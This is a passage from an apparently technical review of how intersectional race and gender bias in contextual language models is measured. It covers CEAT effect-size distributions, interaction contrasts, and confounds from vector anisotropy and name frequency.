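Here τ² is the between-sample variance, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of studies minus one. With 1,000 or more context samples, t is about 1.96 and SE² is negligible, so the interval is roughly the mean plus or minus 2τ.

Siemens and colleagues also propose reporting the estimated share of effects that exceed a meaningful threshold in each direction. In one example, exercise programmes for people with heart failure improve scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire by 7.4 points on average, and a difference of five points is enough to matter to patients. From the spread between studies, Siemens and colleagues estimate that the programmes would bring a meaningful benefit in about 65 percent of comparable studies, meaningful harm in about 3 percent,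 and no important difference in the remaining 32 percent.

For GPT-2 on test I1, with a standard deviation of 0.9 (the middle of the possible range) and a normal shape, these measures describe the distribution of effect sizes much more fully than the mean of 0.05 and the p-value of 0.06.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Combined effect size | 0.05 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | −0.01 to 0.11 |
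| Standard deviation of d | 0.9 |
| Share of samples below zero | 48% |
| Share above 0.5 | 31% |
| Share below −0.5 | 27% |
| 95% prediction interval | −1.7 to 1.8 |

Anyone with all 10,000 values can count the shares directly and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval, without assuming any particular shape. Higgins and colleagues warn against doing this in medicine, because each trial has its own sampling error and so the observed results vary more than the true effects. The warning applies less to CEAT, where the program computes each d exactly from the chosen vectors and all the variation between samples comes from the sentences.

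*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* stresses that prediction intervals need careful interpretation even when their coverage is right on average. In CEAT, the interval describes new combinations of sentences from the same collection, with the same names and traits. It does not account for switching to another collection, which moved GPT's mean on test I2 from −0.09 to 0.23.

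Another common statistic, I², is best left out. It gives the percentage of the observed variance that error cannot explain, and *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* notes that researchers often mistake it for a measure of how widely the effects vary. In CEAT it would be almost meaningless, because its value depends on how error variance is defined. For the effect sizes 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7, I² is 78 percent with an error variance of 0.2 and 99.7 percent with 0.0025.

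### Where the variation comes from

A histogram shows how much the effect size d varies, but not why. To estimate how much of the variance comes from each source, the analyst can use the extended Bayesian model or resample one kind of sentence at a time while holding the others fixed.

For GPT-2 on test I1, the spread of effect sizes gives a rough estimate of how much variation comes from the sentences around the 24 names. If only those sentences changed and the attribute vectors stayed fixed, d would have a standard deviation of at most about √(2/12), or 0.41, because the analyst draws each name's sentence independently and high and low scores partly cancel out within each group. The actual standard deviation is 0.8 to 1.0. The sentences around the names can therefore account for at most 0.17 of a total variance of 0.64 to 1.0, or about a quarter. The rest must involve the sentences around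 the attribute words, which can shift the scores of a whole group of names at once.

When this test shows that bias in GPT-2 varies with context, most of the variation therefore depends on the sentences that supply the attribute words, for example whether "rich" comes from a comment about money or one about chocolate cake. Less of it depends on whether Latoya appears in a sentence about work or one about a party. An analyst who wants to study how context affects the representation of people should keep the attribute vectors constant, perhaps by averaging each one over many sentences.

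The histogram also averages over the words within each context sample, which can completely hide differences between words. Suppose that six of the 12 African American women's names always have an association score of 0.1, the other six always have −0.1, and all the European American men's names score zero. Every context sample then gives d = 0, so the histogram is a single bar at zero, even though the model has a strong and stable association for each of the women's names. A table of each name's average score would show these associations.

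The spread of d is a poor guide to what happens to a single name in a single sentence, because d compares averages. Averaging 12 independent scores divides their standard deviation by √12, or about 3.5, but a system that processes one person's name at a time does no such averaging. Wolfe and colleagues address a related ambiguity by reporting each group's association with each attribute set separately. An analyst could also draw a histogram for each of these associations.

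Finally, someone should read the sentences behind the extreme values. A good way to find them is to score every stored name vector against averaged attribute vectors, rank the sentences for each name, and read the top and bottom of the list. Looking up the context samples with the highest and lowest d is not enough, because each one combines 50 unrelated sentences. For common words, CEAT also draws without replacement, so a given sentence appears in only one of the 10,000 samples and its influence cannot be separated from that of the other 49. Learning that the high scores for Aisha come from insults and the low scores from song lyrics would be more informative than any summary statistic. Reading the sentences may also expose mistakes, such as a name that mostly refers to a city or a brand.

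### When one number is enough

Guo and Caliskan have good reasons to want a single summary. Some earlier studies used only a few template sentences and found no significant bias where CEAT found it. An average over 10,000 combinations is much harder to manipulate by choosing convenient sentences, and it changes little when another analyst repeats the procedure on the same collection.

A single number also makes results easier to compare. Fourteen tests on four models produce 56 histograms. Guo and Caliskan print two and keep the rest in their online repository. When the distribution is narrow and far from zero, as with ELMo on test I4, the mean describes most of the context samples well and the histogram adds little.

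The mean can also be the right quantity when only the total matters. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a health service, which may care most about a treatment's average benefit across all its patients. Someone studying the overall slant of a large body of text might reasonably focus on the mean too. The case for the mean is weaker when the concern is discrimination against individuals. An applicant who loses a job because of an unfavourable association isn't helped by a favourable one in someone else's application, so opposite effects may cancel out in the mean even though individuals are still harmed.

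## Comparing groups: when is a bias intersectional?

A large effect for African American women's names might reflect an association that the model has for all African American names, or for all women's names, so it does not by itself show an intersectional bias. Researchers use "intersectional" for at least three findings, and each one needs a different comparison.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

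| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| African American women have the largest gap from European American men | Every group's gap from European American men, on the same attribute words |
| Their gap is larger than the race gap and the gender gap added together | Mean scores for all four groups, in the same units |
| They attract traits of their own | A separate result for each trait, comparing African American women with African American men and with European American women |

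A group can have the largest gap even when the effects of race and gender simply add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model rates women three points higher on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher on depression, than a reference person, who is a Hindu man. If the effects add, a Muslim woman differs from the reference by three points on anxiety and four on depression, so her distance from it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. That is farther than either identity alone would put her, but there is no interaction, because combining the identities has no effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

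In many audits, a group's treatment counts as intersectional if the group does worse than each of its identities alone. Rahul and colleagues tried this rule on 150 artificial data sets built without any interactions. With a significance test that checks only whether identity matters at all, the rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs of identities per data set. Their method, which compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. The rule can also miss real interactions, because if two effects point in opposite directions, the combined group may be close to the average even though its identities interact.

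Two biases can do serious harm even when their effects only add up, and Crenshaw's crossroads analogy includes women who face both kinds of discrimination at once. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, write that failing to find a statistical interaction "neither proves nor disproves the existence of intersectional experiences". In health research, *Understanding unequal ageing* describes large differences between intersectional groups that come mostly from additive effects. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), most work on AI also fits the additive view because it measures disparities between subgroups without testing for interactions.

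Tests I2 and I4 use traits that were emergent in the students' answers, but they do not check whether those traits are also emergent in the model. They compare the women's names only with European American men's names. If a model linked "confident" and "overweight" with all African American names, I2 would still give a positive d.

### Three groups against one reference group

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, made a comparison that addresses the claim about the largest gap. They used European American men's names as the reference and compared them in turn with the names of African American men, European American women and African American women, with the same pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes each time. They placed the names in SEAT's template sentences and computed each effect size twice, once from the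 vector for the whole sentence and once from the vector for the name within it.

The first number in each table cell comes from the sentence vector and the second from the name's vector. A positive number means the European American men's names are closer to the pleasant words.

| Model | African American men | European American women | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | −0.44 / −0.02 | −0.58 / 0.02 | −0.42 / 0.07 |
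| BERT-base | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.14 / −0.59 | 1.48 / 0.42 |
| BERT-large | 1.05 / 0.43 | −0.05 / 0.50 | 1.68 / 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.79 / 1.11 | −0.45 / −0.27 | −0.06 / 1.26 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.17 / −0.56 | 0.28 / −0.31 | −0.56 / −0.43 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 0.21 / −0.49 | −0.07 / −0.03 | −0.78 / 0.16 |

Tan and Celis conclude that African American women fare worse than either African American men or European American women. They base this on the cases where the comparison with African American women was significant. In all but one, that comparison also had the largest effect size of the three. The exception is the name's vector in BERT-base, where the effect was 0.42 for African American women and 0.85 for African American men.

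Looking only at significant results favours this conclusion, because a large effect size is more likely to be significant. Tan and Celis also report results for GloVe and for names without a sentence, which brings the total to 20 combinations of model and vector type. The effect size for African American women is the highest of the three in 10 of them. If the order were random, it would be the highest in about seven, so the full table supports the claim only weakly.

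The type of vector often matters more than the group. For African American women, switching from the sentence vector to the name's vector lowers the effect in BERT-large from 1.68 to 0.26 and raises it in GPT from −0.06 to 1.26. Tan and Celis recommend using both types. Across all their tests on the six contextual models, at least one of the two gave a significant result in 93 cases. Of these, only 35 were significant with both types, 34 only with the word's vector, and 24 only with the sentence vector.

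If a model splits a name into pieces, Tan and Celis use only the first piece's vector, so GPT's 1.26 may partly reflect fragments of names. Also, the European American men's names come from WEAT, while the other three lists come from a different study. Any difference between the two sources, such as how common the names are, affects all three comparisons.

Tan and Celis describe their work as a preliminary look at how identities interact. Their three comparisons can show which group has the largest gap, but do not test whether that gap exceeds the sum of the other two gaps.

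### Are intersectional biases the strongest?

Guo and Caliskan make the stronger claim that biases against African American and Mexican American women have the largest effect sizes of all the social biases they tested. Their main results only partly support this. With random sentences, the largest effect in tests I1 to I4 exceeds the largest effect in the race and gender tests for ELMo (1.51 against 1.27) and narrowly for GPT-2 (0.38 against 0.36). But the career and family test has a larger effect than any of I1 to I4 in BERT (0.92 against 0.86), as does the science and arts test in GPT (0.26 against 0.16). With fixed sentences, the claim holds for ELMo and BERT but not for GPT or GPT-2.

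The attribute words are a more serious problem, because the intersectional tests match each group's names with traits that people had listed for that group, while the race tests use general words for pleasant and unpleasant things. A larger d in the intersectional tests might therefore come from better-matched attributes.

A supplement to the same paper allows a fairer comparison because it tests every pair of groups on the same attributes. The table shows the results with random sentences and 1,000 context samples. Positive numbers mean that European American men's names are closer to the pleasant, career or science words.

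| Attributes | Group compared with European American men | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant / unpleasant | African American men | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| | European American women | −0.49 | −0.33 | −0.01 | −0.53 |
| | African American women | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Career / family | African American men | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.36 | 0.42 |
| | European American women | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
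| | African American women | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Science / arts | African American men | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| | European American women | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| | African American women | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.19 |

The claim fails for pleasantness. In three of the four models, African American women's names are closer to the pleasant words than European American men's names, and in BERT they are only slightly farther away. All four differences have the same signs with the fixed sentences. African American men's names have a much larger disadvantage in ELMo and BERT. Within each of the three ethnic groups, women's names are closer to the pleasant words than men's names in every model, although the difference is negligible for European Americans in GPT. The race and gender effects on African American women's names are therefore in opposite directions in ELMo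 and BERT.

Test I1 compares these same two lists of names and changes only the attribute words, but ELMo's effect size goes from −0.35 to 1.24. The large effect on I1 therefore probably does not come from a general association between African American women's names and unpleasant words. ELMo seems to have learned something closer to the specific stereotypes, but we can't tell much from this result about whether these are stronger than its stereotypes about other groups.

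The career and family results mostly reflect gender. The gap is largest for African American women in BERT and GPT-2, and for European American women in ELMo and GPT. The gaps for Mexican American women's names, which are not in the table, are 1.14, 0.68, 0.09 and 0.68, larger than those for European American women only in GPT-2.

The science and arts results support the claim best. African American women have the largest gap in ELMo, BERT and GPT, with both random and fixed sentences. However, with 12 names per group, effects near zero have a standard error of roughly 0.4 from the choice of names, so the differences in BERT and GPT could be due to the particular names. GPT-2 has no gap in the stereotypical direction for any of the three groups.

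A researcher could test the claim directly by giving every group its own list of traits from the students' answers. For example, one test would compare African American men's names with European American men's names, using the traits listed for African American men. Another would compare European American women's names with European American men's names, using the traits listed for European American women. Guo and Caliskan ran such tests only for African American and Mexican American women.

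### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast measures how far a group's score departs from what the separate race and gender differences add up to. It uses the mean association score s of each of the four groups:

contrast = (African American women − African American men) − (European American women − European American men)

Each bracket is a gender gap, so the contrast is zero when the gender gap is the same in both ethnic groups. Rearranging the terms shows that the contrast also equals the race gap among women minus the race gap among men.

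Suppose a pleasantness test gives these invented means:

| Group | Mean association score |
|---|---|
| European American men | 0.06 |
| European American women | 0.05 |
| African American men | 0.03 |
| African American women | −0.01 |

Among European Americans, women score 0.01 lower than men. Among men, African Americans score 0.03 lower than European Americans. If the two differences simply added up, African American women would score 0.06 − 0.01 − 0.03 = 0.02. That would still be the lowest score of the four groups, but there would be no interaction. Their actual score is −0.01, so the contrast is −0.03.

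Health researchers divide disparities in the same way. *Intersectional equity in health care* uses the most privileged group as the reference and splits the joint disparity into two "referent" disparities and an excess. In the example, the joint disparity is −0.07, the referent disparities are −0.01 for gender and −0.03 for race, and the excess is the remaining −0.03.

The contrast does not show which group is responsible for the interaction. African American women score 0.03 lower than the other three groups' scores would predict, but by the same method, European American women score 0.03 higher than predicted. Some analysts avoid choosing a reference group by measuring how far each group departs from the overall average after removing the average race and gender effects. With four groups of equal size, this divides the contrast by four, so African American women would be 0.0075 below expectation.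 Two papers can therefore report the same interaction with sizes that differ by a factor of four.

Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction between two treatments in the same additive way, but also with ratios of response rates, and the two definitions can give different answers for the same data. Association scores can be zero or negative, so ratios of them make little sense, and the additive definition is the natural choice here.

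### Why effect sizes cannot be added

Checking whether published values of d for race and gender add up to less than the value for African American women does not show whether a bias is intersectional. Each d has its own denominator, which grows with the gap between the two groups being compared.

Suppose the names within each group in the invented example have a standard deviation of 0.02. The population formula then gives the following effect sizes, each measured against European American men.

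| Comparison group | Gap in mean score | Denominator | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American women | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.49 |
| African American men | 0.03 | 0.025 | 1.20 |
| African American women, if the effects simply add | 0.04 | 0.028 | 1.41 |
| African American women, actual score | 0.07 | 0.040 | 1.74 |

The race and gender effect sizes add up to 1.69. If there were no interaction, d for African American women would be 1.41, and an analyst who added effect sizes would wrongly conclude that the combined bias was smaller than the sum of the two biases. With the actual scores, d is 1.74, so the same analyst would conclude that the biases are almost perfectly additive and miss an interaction that accounts for three-sevenths of the gap.

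Published results show the same problem. The gap between European American men and African American women must equal the gap between European American and African American men plus the gap between African American men and women. For career and family words in ELMo, Guo and Caliskan report effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.94 for these two smaller gaps, which add up to 1.26, but they report 1.10 for the full gap.

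The signs of effect sizes are sometimes more informative than their magnitudes. On science and arts in BERT, African American women are farther from science than European American men (0.47 with the fixed sentences), but African American men (−0.03) and European American women (−0.04) are not. Two gaps that are zero or slightly reversed cannot add up to a clearly positive one, even if the effect sizes have different denominators, so this pattern suggests an interaction, though it needs confirmation with other names.

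### A contrast for every context sample

CEAT can produce a distribution of interaction contrasts with only a small change to its procedure:

1. Draw one stored vector for every name in all four groups, which makes 48 vectors with 12 names per group.
2. Draw one vector for every attribute word and use these same attribute vectors for all 48 names.
3. Compute each name's association score and the mean for each group.
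4. Compute the contrast from the four means.
5. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and plot the results.

This distribution cannot be calculated from the published tables, because they contain only averages of standardised effects from separate two-group tests. An analyst who has the stored vectors can calculate it without running the language model again.

Using the same attribute vectors for all four groups removes much of the noise. If an odd sentence for "rich" raises every name's score equally, the increase cancels out of the contrast. It also cancels if the sentence equally raises the scores of all the women's names, or of all the African American names. Only shifts that change the gender gap differently in the two ethnic groups remain. This helps considerably in a model such as GPT-2, where the sentences around the attribute words may cause most of the spread in d.

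To standardise the contrast, a researcher should divide every value by one fixed number, such as the typical standard deviation of scores within the four groups. Dividing each context sample by its own standard deviation would make the denominators unequal again.

The mean contrast can hide opposite interactions in different contexts, just as a combined effect size can hide opposite effects. In *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025) similarly found that two chat models' biased outputs varied with context even for the same combination of attributes. The shares of context samples with positive and negative contrasts are therefore worth reporting.

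WEAT's permutation test is unsuitable for testing whether the interaction is significant. Shuffling all the names among the four groups removes the race and gender effects along with the interaction, so a small p-value may only reflect an effect of race or gender. Rahul and colleagues use a procedure that keeps the race and gender effects. To apply it to names, an analyst would average each name's score over all its contexts and predict that average from race and gender alone. The analyst would then randomly flip the signs of the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and recompute the contrast. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large a contrast can arise by chance when the effects of race and gender are additive.

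Interactions are also harder to detect than simple gaps. If the average scores of names within a group have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two groups of 12 names has a standard error of σ√(2/12), or 0.41σ. The contrast involves four groups, so its standard error is σ√(4/12), or 0.58σ. In the invented example that is about 0.012, so the contrast of −0.03 is 2.6 standard errors from zero. A test at the usual 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction only if the true contrast is at least about 1.6σ. A non-significant contrast from 12 names per group is therefore weak evidence that the effects of race and gender simply add together.

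### Less feminine than White women, less Black than Black men

Some researchers have asked how closely a model's vectors for Black women match the categories "woman" and "Black", without using any traits. Crenshaw's argument suggests the match may be poor, because the courts treated white women as the standard case of women and Black men as the standard case of Black people.

Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, tested this with representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience that compares patterns of distances. To test whether Black or White women's names are closer to the concept "female", the method works as follows:

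1. Draw 10 names of Black women, 10 names of White women and 10 words for the female category.
2. Measure how dissimilar the model's vectors are for every pair of these 30 items.
3. Write down an ideal pattern in which the Black women's names belong with the female words and the White women's names are separate, and a second pattern with the two groups of names swapped.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the model's distances and each ideal pattern.
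5. Repeat with 100 random draws and test whether one pattern consistently fits better.

The two ideal patterns differ only in which group is close to the concept words, so the method in effect tests which group is closer to them. Lepori used names for GloVe and phrases such as "the Black woman", placed in template sentences, for BERT. For each group, the numbers below give the correlation with the pattern in which that group is close to the concept words.

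| Model | Concept | Black women | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Female | 0.091 | White women, 0.669 |
| GloVe | Black | 0.174 | Black men, 0.298 |
| BERT | Female | 0.050 | White women, 0.110 |
| BERT | Black | 0.253 | Black men, 0.289 |

The direction of all four differences is consistent with Crenshaw's argument. The gap in GloVe for the female concept is large, but the gaps in BERT are small. Lepori reports p below 0.001 for every difference, but the 100 draws reuse the same limited lists, so these p-values have the same weakness as CEAT's. The GloVe test also uses questionable words for the Black category: "Black", "Africa" and the names of 10 countries. This GloVe embedding was trained on Wikipedia and news text, where country names may often appear near the names of male politicians and athletes.

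None of these four comparisons tests for an interaction. Black women's names could be farther from the female words than White women's names just because all Black names, including men's, are farther from them. Only a comparison of all four groups could show whether this is the case.

Lepori ran a check beforehand that comes closer to such a comparison. He tested whether BERT places women's names nearer to female words than men's names. It did for White names, with correlations of 0.373 for the women and 0.020 for the men. For Black names the order reversed, with 0.116 for the women and 0.323 for the men. A gender gap that changes direction between two ethnic groups is an interaction on any reasonable scale. Lepori took the result as a sign that BERT's vectors for Black women's names contain little information, and he used phrases instead of names in the remaining BERT tests.

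### Gender and race as directions in BERT

Jiang and Fellbaum (2020) reached a similar result with a different method in *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*. They took BERT-base vectors for 13 names from each of the four groups and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

In an analysis of all 52 names together, the main direction separated African American from European American names, apart from a few men's names. The next direction separated European American women from European American men, but the African American names overlapped near the middle. In separate analyses of each ethnic group, the main direction among the European American names was gender, while neither of the two main directions among the African American names cleanly separated women from men.

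They also computed the cosine similarity between directions from different sets of words:

| Direction | Compared with | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from pronouns | Gender, from European American names | 0.50 |
| Gender, from pronouns | Gender, from African American names | −0.03 |
| Gender, from European American names | Gender, from African American names | −0.02 |
| Race, from women's names | Race, from men's names | 0.55 |
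| Gender, from pronouns | Race, from men's names | 0.04 |
| Gender, from pronouns | Race, from women's names | −0.15 |

The pronoun direction comes from just four words: "he", "him", "she" and "her". European American names and African American men's names fall on the side of the matching pronouns, but African American women's names do not fall clearly on the female side. Jiang and Fellbaum conclude that gender in BERT depends on race, and that treating the two as separate directions may make African American women invisible.

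The overlap between African American men's and women's names supports this conclusion better than the cosine similarities do. The "gender direction" for African American names is the direction along which those names vary most, and Jiang and Fellbaum's plots show that it does not separate women from men. It could instead reflect how common the names are, or how BERT splits them into tokens. Its near-zero similarity to the pronoun direction is therefore unsurprising and does not show that BERT has a different concept of gender for African Americans.

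The last row of the table also does not demonstrate an interaction, because race and gender directions can overlap even when their effects are additive. This would happen, for example, if all African American names were shifted towards "he" by the same small amount, whether they were women's or men's names.

A more direct test would subtract the average vector for men's names from the average vector for women's names in each ethnic group, and then compare the two differences. Subtracting one difference from the other gives a vector version of the interaction contrast:

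v = (African American women − African American men) − (European American women − European American men)

If the analyst first scales all the vectors to length one, the ordinary interaction contrast for any pair of attribute sets A and B is the dot product of v with the difference between their average vectors (A minus B). If v is zero, no choice of traits can produce an interaction. Otherwise, comparing v with the vectors for individual traits shows where the interaction appears, which would help in the search for emergent stereotypes.

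Jiang and Fellbaum studied one model and 13 names per group, and reported no measure of uncertainty. Still, their result and Lepori's failed check both suggest that BERT does not reliably represent African American women's given names as female. By contrast, Guo and Caliskan found that African American men's and women's names in BERT differ on career and family words, by a d of 0.84 with random Reddit sentences and 0.32 with fixed ones. One possible reason is that Reddit sentences often contain "she", "her" or other clues to gender that a name alone does not provide. Before measuring an intersectional bias, a researcher should therefore test whether the names' vectors differ by gender and by race in the sentences that the study will use.

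## Vector geometry and word frequency as rival explanations

An effect size can be high or low for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. A model's vectors may point in such similar directions that cosine similarity barely reflects differences in meaning, or one group's names may be much rarer than another's in the training text. Either problem can create, hide or reverse an apparent intersectional bias.

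### When all vectors point the same way

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. Without it, two randomly chosen words would have a cosine similarity of about zero on average. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured this average over 2,000 vectors from each of several models. It was 0.06 for word2vec and 0.19 for GloVe, which are both static embeddings. In the top layers of BERT and GPT-2, it was 0.82 and 0.997 respectively.

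A single large shared coordinate is enough to produce such values. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. If both gain a first coordinate of 50, they become (50, 1, 2) and (50, 2, −1), and their similarity rises to 2,500/2,505, or 0.998. Even the opposite vectors (1, 2) and (−1, −2) have a similarity of 0.996 after the same change. For vectors of this length, similarities that ranged from −1 to 1 now range only from 0.996 to 1.

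This compression has little effect on d by itself, because d divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Large coordinates distort d when they vary between words. Suppose the second coordinate represents pleasantness, the pleasant attribute word is (50, 1) and the unpleasant one is (50, −1). The names (50, 1) and (25, 1) are equally pleasant, but their association scores are 0.0008 and 0.0016, so the second appears twice as pleasant. A large coordinate could also reflect something like word frequency. If pleasant words and one group's names both have high values on it, the test will show an association between them.

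*VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) traces the anisotropy of GPT-2's top layer to a handful of coordinates with much larger values than the rest. Its experiments indicate that GPT-2 uses the dominant directions to represent sentence grammar, which helps it predict the next word. But these directions interfere with a test that compares word meanings.

### Context or geometry in GPT-2?

Guo and Caliskan's explanation for GPT-2's low average effects and wide spread relies on Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. For a word with vectors w₁ to wₙ from n sentences, self-similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

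self-similarity = mean of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all i ≠ j

A static embedding would score 1. To correct for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of randomly chosen words from the same layer. The adjusted score fell towards the upper layers in all three models and was lowest in GPT-2, where it came close to zero in the last layer. In every layer of every model, a single fixed vector could explain, on average, less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's vectors. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have few distinct senses, so the variety of surrounding sentences seems to matter more than the number of meanings.

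Guo and Caliskan noticed that models with lower self-similarity also had lower average bias and more variation in d. They suggest that vectors in the upper layers of newer models almost overfit to their sentences. If a name's vector mostly reflects the sentence around it, its associations will vary widely between sentences, and their average will be small.

The adjusted score cannot be high in GPT-2's last layer, which weakens this explanation. Two vectors for the same word have a similarity of at most 1, so subtracting the baseline of 0.997 leaves at most 0.003, even for a word whose vector never changes. The near-zero score therefore results from anisotropy and is not independent evidence about context. The pattern also rests on three models, since Ethayarajh did not test GPT.

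The rival explanation is that GPT-2 has learned the associations but cosine similarity does not detect them in that layer. The control tests favour this explanation, because GPT-2's CEAT scores were only 0.14 for flowers and insects and −0.27 for musical instruments and weapons. People surely write more pleasantly about flowers than about insects in most sentences, so averaging over 10,000 context samples should produce a clear effect.

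The controls show that the test is failing, but they do not prove why. The first explanation could still hold if the sentence completely overwhelms the word, whether the word is "tulip" or "Latoya". Two further experiments can separate the explanations. One puts every word in the same sentence, so that differences in context cannot matter. The other corrects the geometry and leaves the sentences unchanged.

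Wolfe and Caliskan placed words in the sentence "This is WORD", scored each one against 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and correlated the scores with human ratings of pleasantness. In GPT-2's top layer the correlation was only 0.32, although every word had the same context. It rose to 0.76 after they removed the dominant directions from the vectors, so the vectors already contained the information about pleasantness. *RPAM* (2026), which uses a newer association measure of the same name, also indicates that GPT-2 holds such associations. It reports correlations of 0.67 to 0.79 with human pleasantness ratings for this model.

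Context still has some influence. The correlation in layer 11 fell from 0.76 with the neutral sentence to 0.55 when Wolfe and Caliskan put pleasant words into unpleasant sentences, such as "It is very unpleasant to think of WORD", and unpleasant words into pleasant ones. Geometry is thus the better explanation for GPT-2's low average, while its wide spread may come from both geometry and context. Running CEAT on corrected vectors would help to separate the two. If the standard deviation of d on test I1 fell from about 0.9 to a much lower value, geometry would be responsible for most of the spread.

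### Rare names and split names

Frequency is a problem because some groups' names are rarer in the text that models learn from. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names. They took each name's most common racial group from mortgage records and its most common gender from 1990 birth records. They counted the names in reconstructions of the models' training text and checked which names each model keeps as a single piece. The table gives the median number of occurrences in Wikipedia and the share of names that BERT keeps whole.

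| Group most associated with the name | Median count in Wikipedia | Kept whole by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1,566 | 8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12% |
| White women | 5,968 | 31% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 33% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56% |
| White men | 28,455 | 62% |

The racial gap in name frequency is much larger among women than among men. The median Black man's name occurs 77 percent as often as the median White man's name, but for women the figure is 26 percent. If frequency affects association scores, this difference can produce a non-zero interaction contrast even when a model has learned no intersectional stereotype.

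BERT, T5 and XLNet all split most of the Black women's names into pieces. In the paper's table, GPT-2 keeps 54 percent of them whole, the highest share for any group. This contradicts the statement in the text that White men's names are the most often whole in every model, so anyone using GPT-2 should run its tokenizer, the program that splits words, on the names to check.

Newer tokenizers have not removed the disparity. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined 12 of them and found that 17.6 percent of names associated with Black people were a single piece in at least one tokenizer, compared with 47.2 percent of names associated with White people. The figures were 25.7 percent for women's names and 49.8 percent for men's. Group differences remained after adjusting for frequency and length. Splitting names may distort vector scores more than it affects what models do, since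 *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the number of pieces did not seem to influence which names models chose.

Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether rarer names are associated with unpleasantness, and the result depended on the model and the choice of attribute words. They placed each name from the three minority groups in the sentence "This person's name is NAME" and correlated its pleasantness score with its frequency. In BERT, the rank correlation was a widely quoted 0.49 with lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, which means that rarer names tended to be closer to the unpleasant words. With lists of eight words each, it dropped to −0.02. In GPT-2, the correlation was close to zero with both pairs of lists. In T5, it was 0.02 with the long lists and 0.23 with the short ones.

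Frequency was also related to gender associations, but in a different way. In BERT, more common women's names were closer to family words than rarer names were, and the correlation between frequency and association with careers was −0.55. A list with too few rare women's names could therefore increase the measured gender bias.

Rare names also respond less to context. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit comments containing "Taylor", replaced it with each of the other names in turn, and measured self-similarity. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models, with rank correlations between frequency and self-similarity from −0.52 to −0.76, depending on the model and layer. Part of a difference in spread between two CEAT histograms may therefore come from how common the names are.

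The paper's title attributes the pattern to overfitting, meaning that the models memorise the few training sentences that contain a rare name. The evidence came from a second measure, which compared a name's vector in later layers with its starting vector. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that measure and could not show a significant link with frequency after fixing it. The overfitting explanation has therefore lost its main support, but the counts, the splitting and the self-similarity results stand because the erratum concerns only the second measure.

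### A bias measure that tracked how often names occurred

A study of American tweets shows how much a frequency effect can mislead. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, asked whether WEAT scores from local tweets match local attitudes. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas, posted between 2010 and 2014, and proceeded as follows:

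1. They trained a word2vec embedding on a sample of tweets from all the areas.
2. For each area, they continued the training on 500,000 local tweets, which gave a local version of the embedding.
3. They ran WEAT on each local version with European American and African American names and pleasant and unpleasant words.
4. They repeated the process five times and averaged the scores for each area.
5. They compared the averages with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation, with and without statistical controls.

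The table shows standardised coefficients, which without controls are ordinary correlations.

| Local measure | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
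| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five correlations in the first column are significant, although the last three have the opposite sign from what one would expect of a measure of anti-Black bias. Most of the five remained significant after van Loon and colleagues controlled for poverty, education, population and region, but none did after they controlled for how often the African American names occurred relative to the European American ones.

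Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Where few Black people live, few tweets contain African American names, so these names end up closer to the unpleasant words. WEAT then measures more bias even if no one has written anything more hostile.

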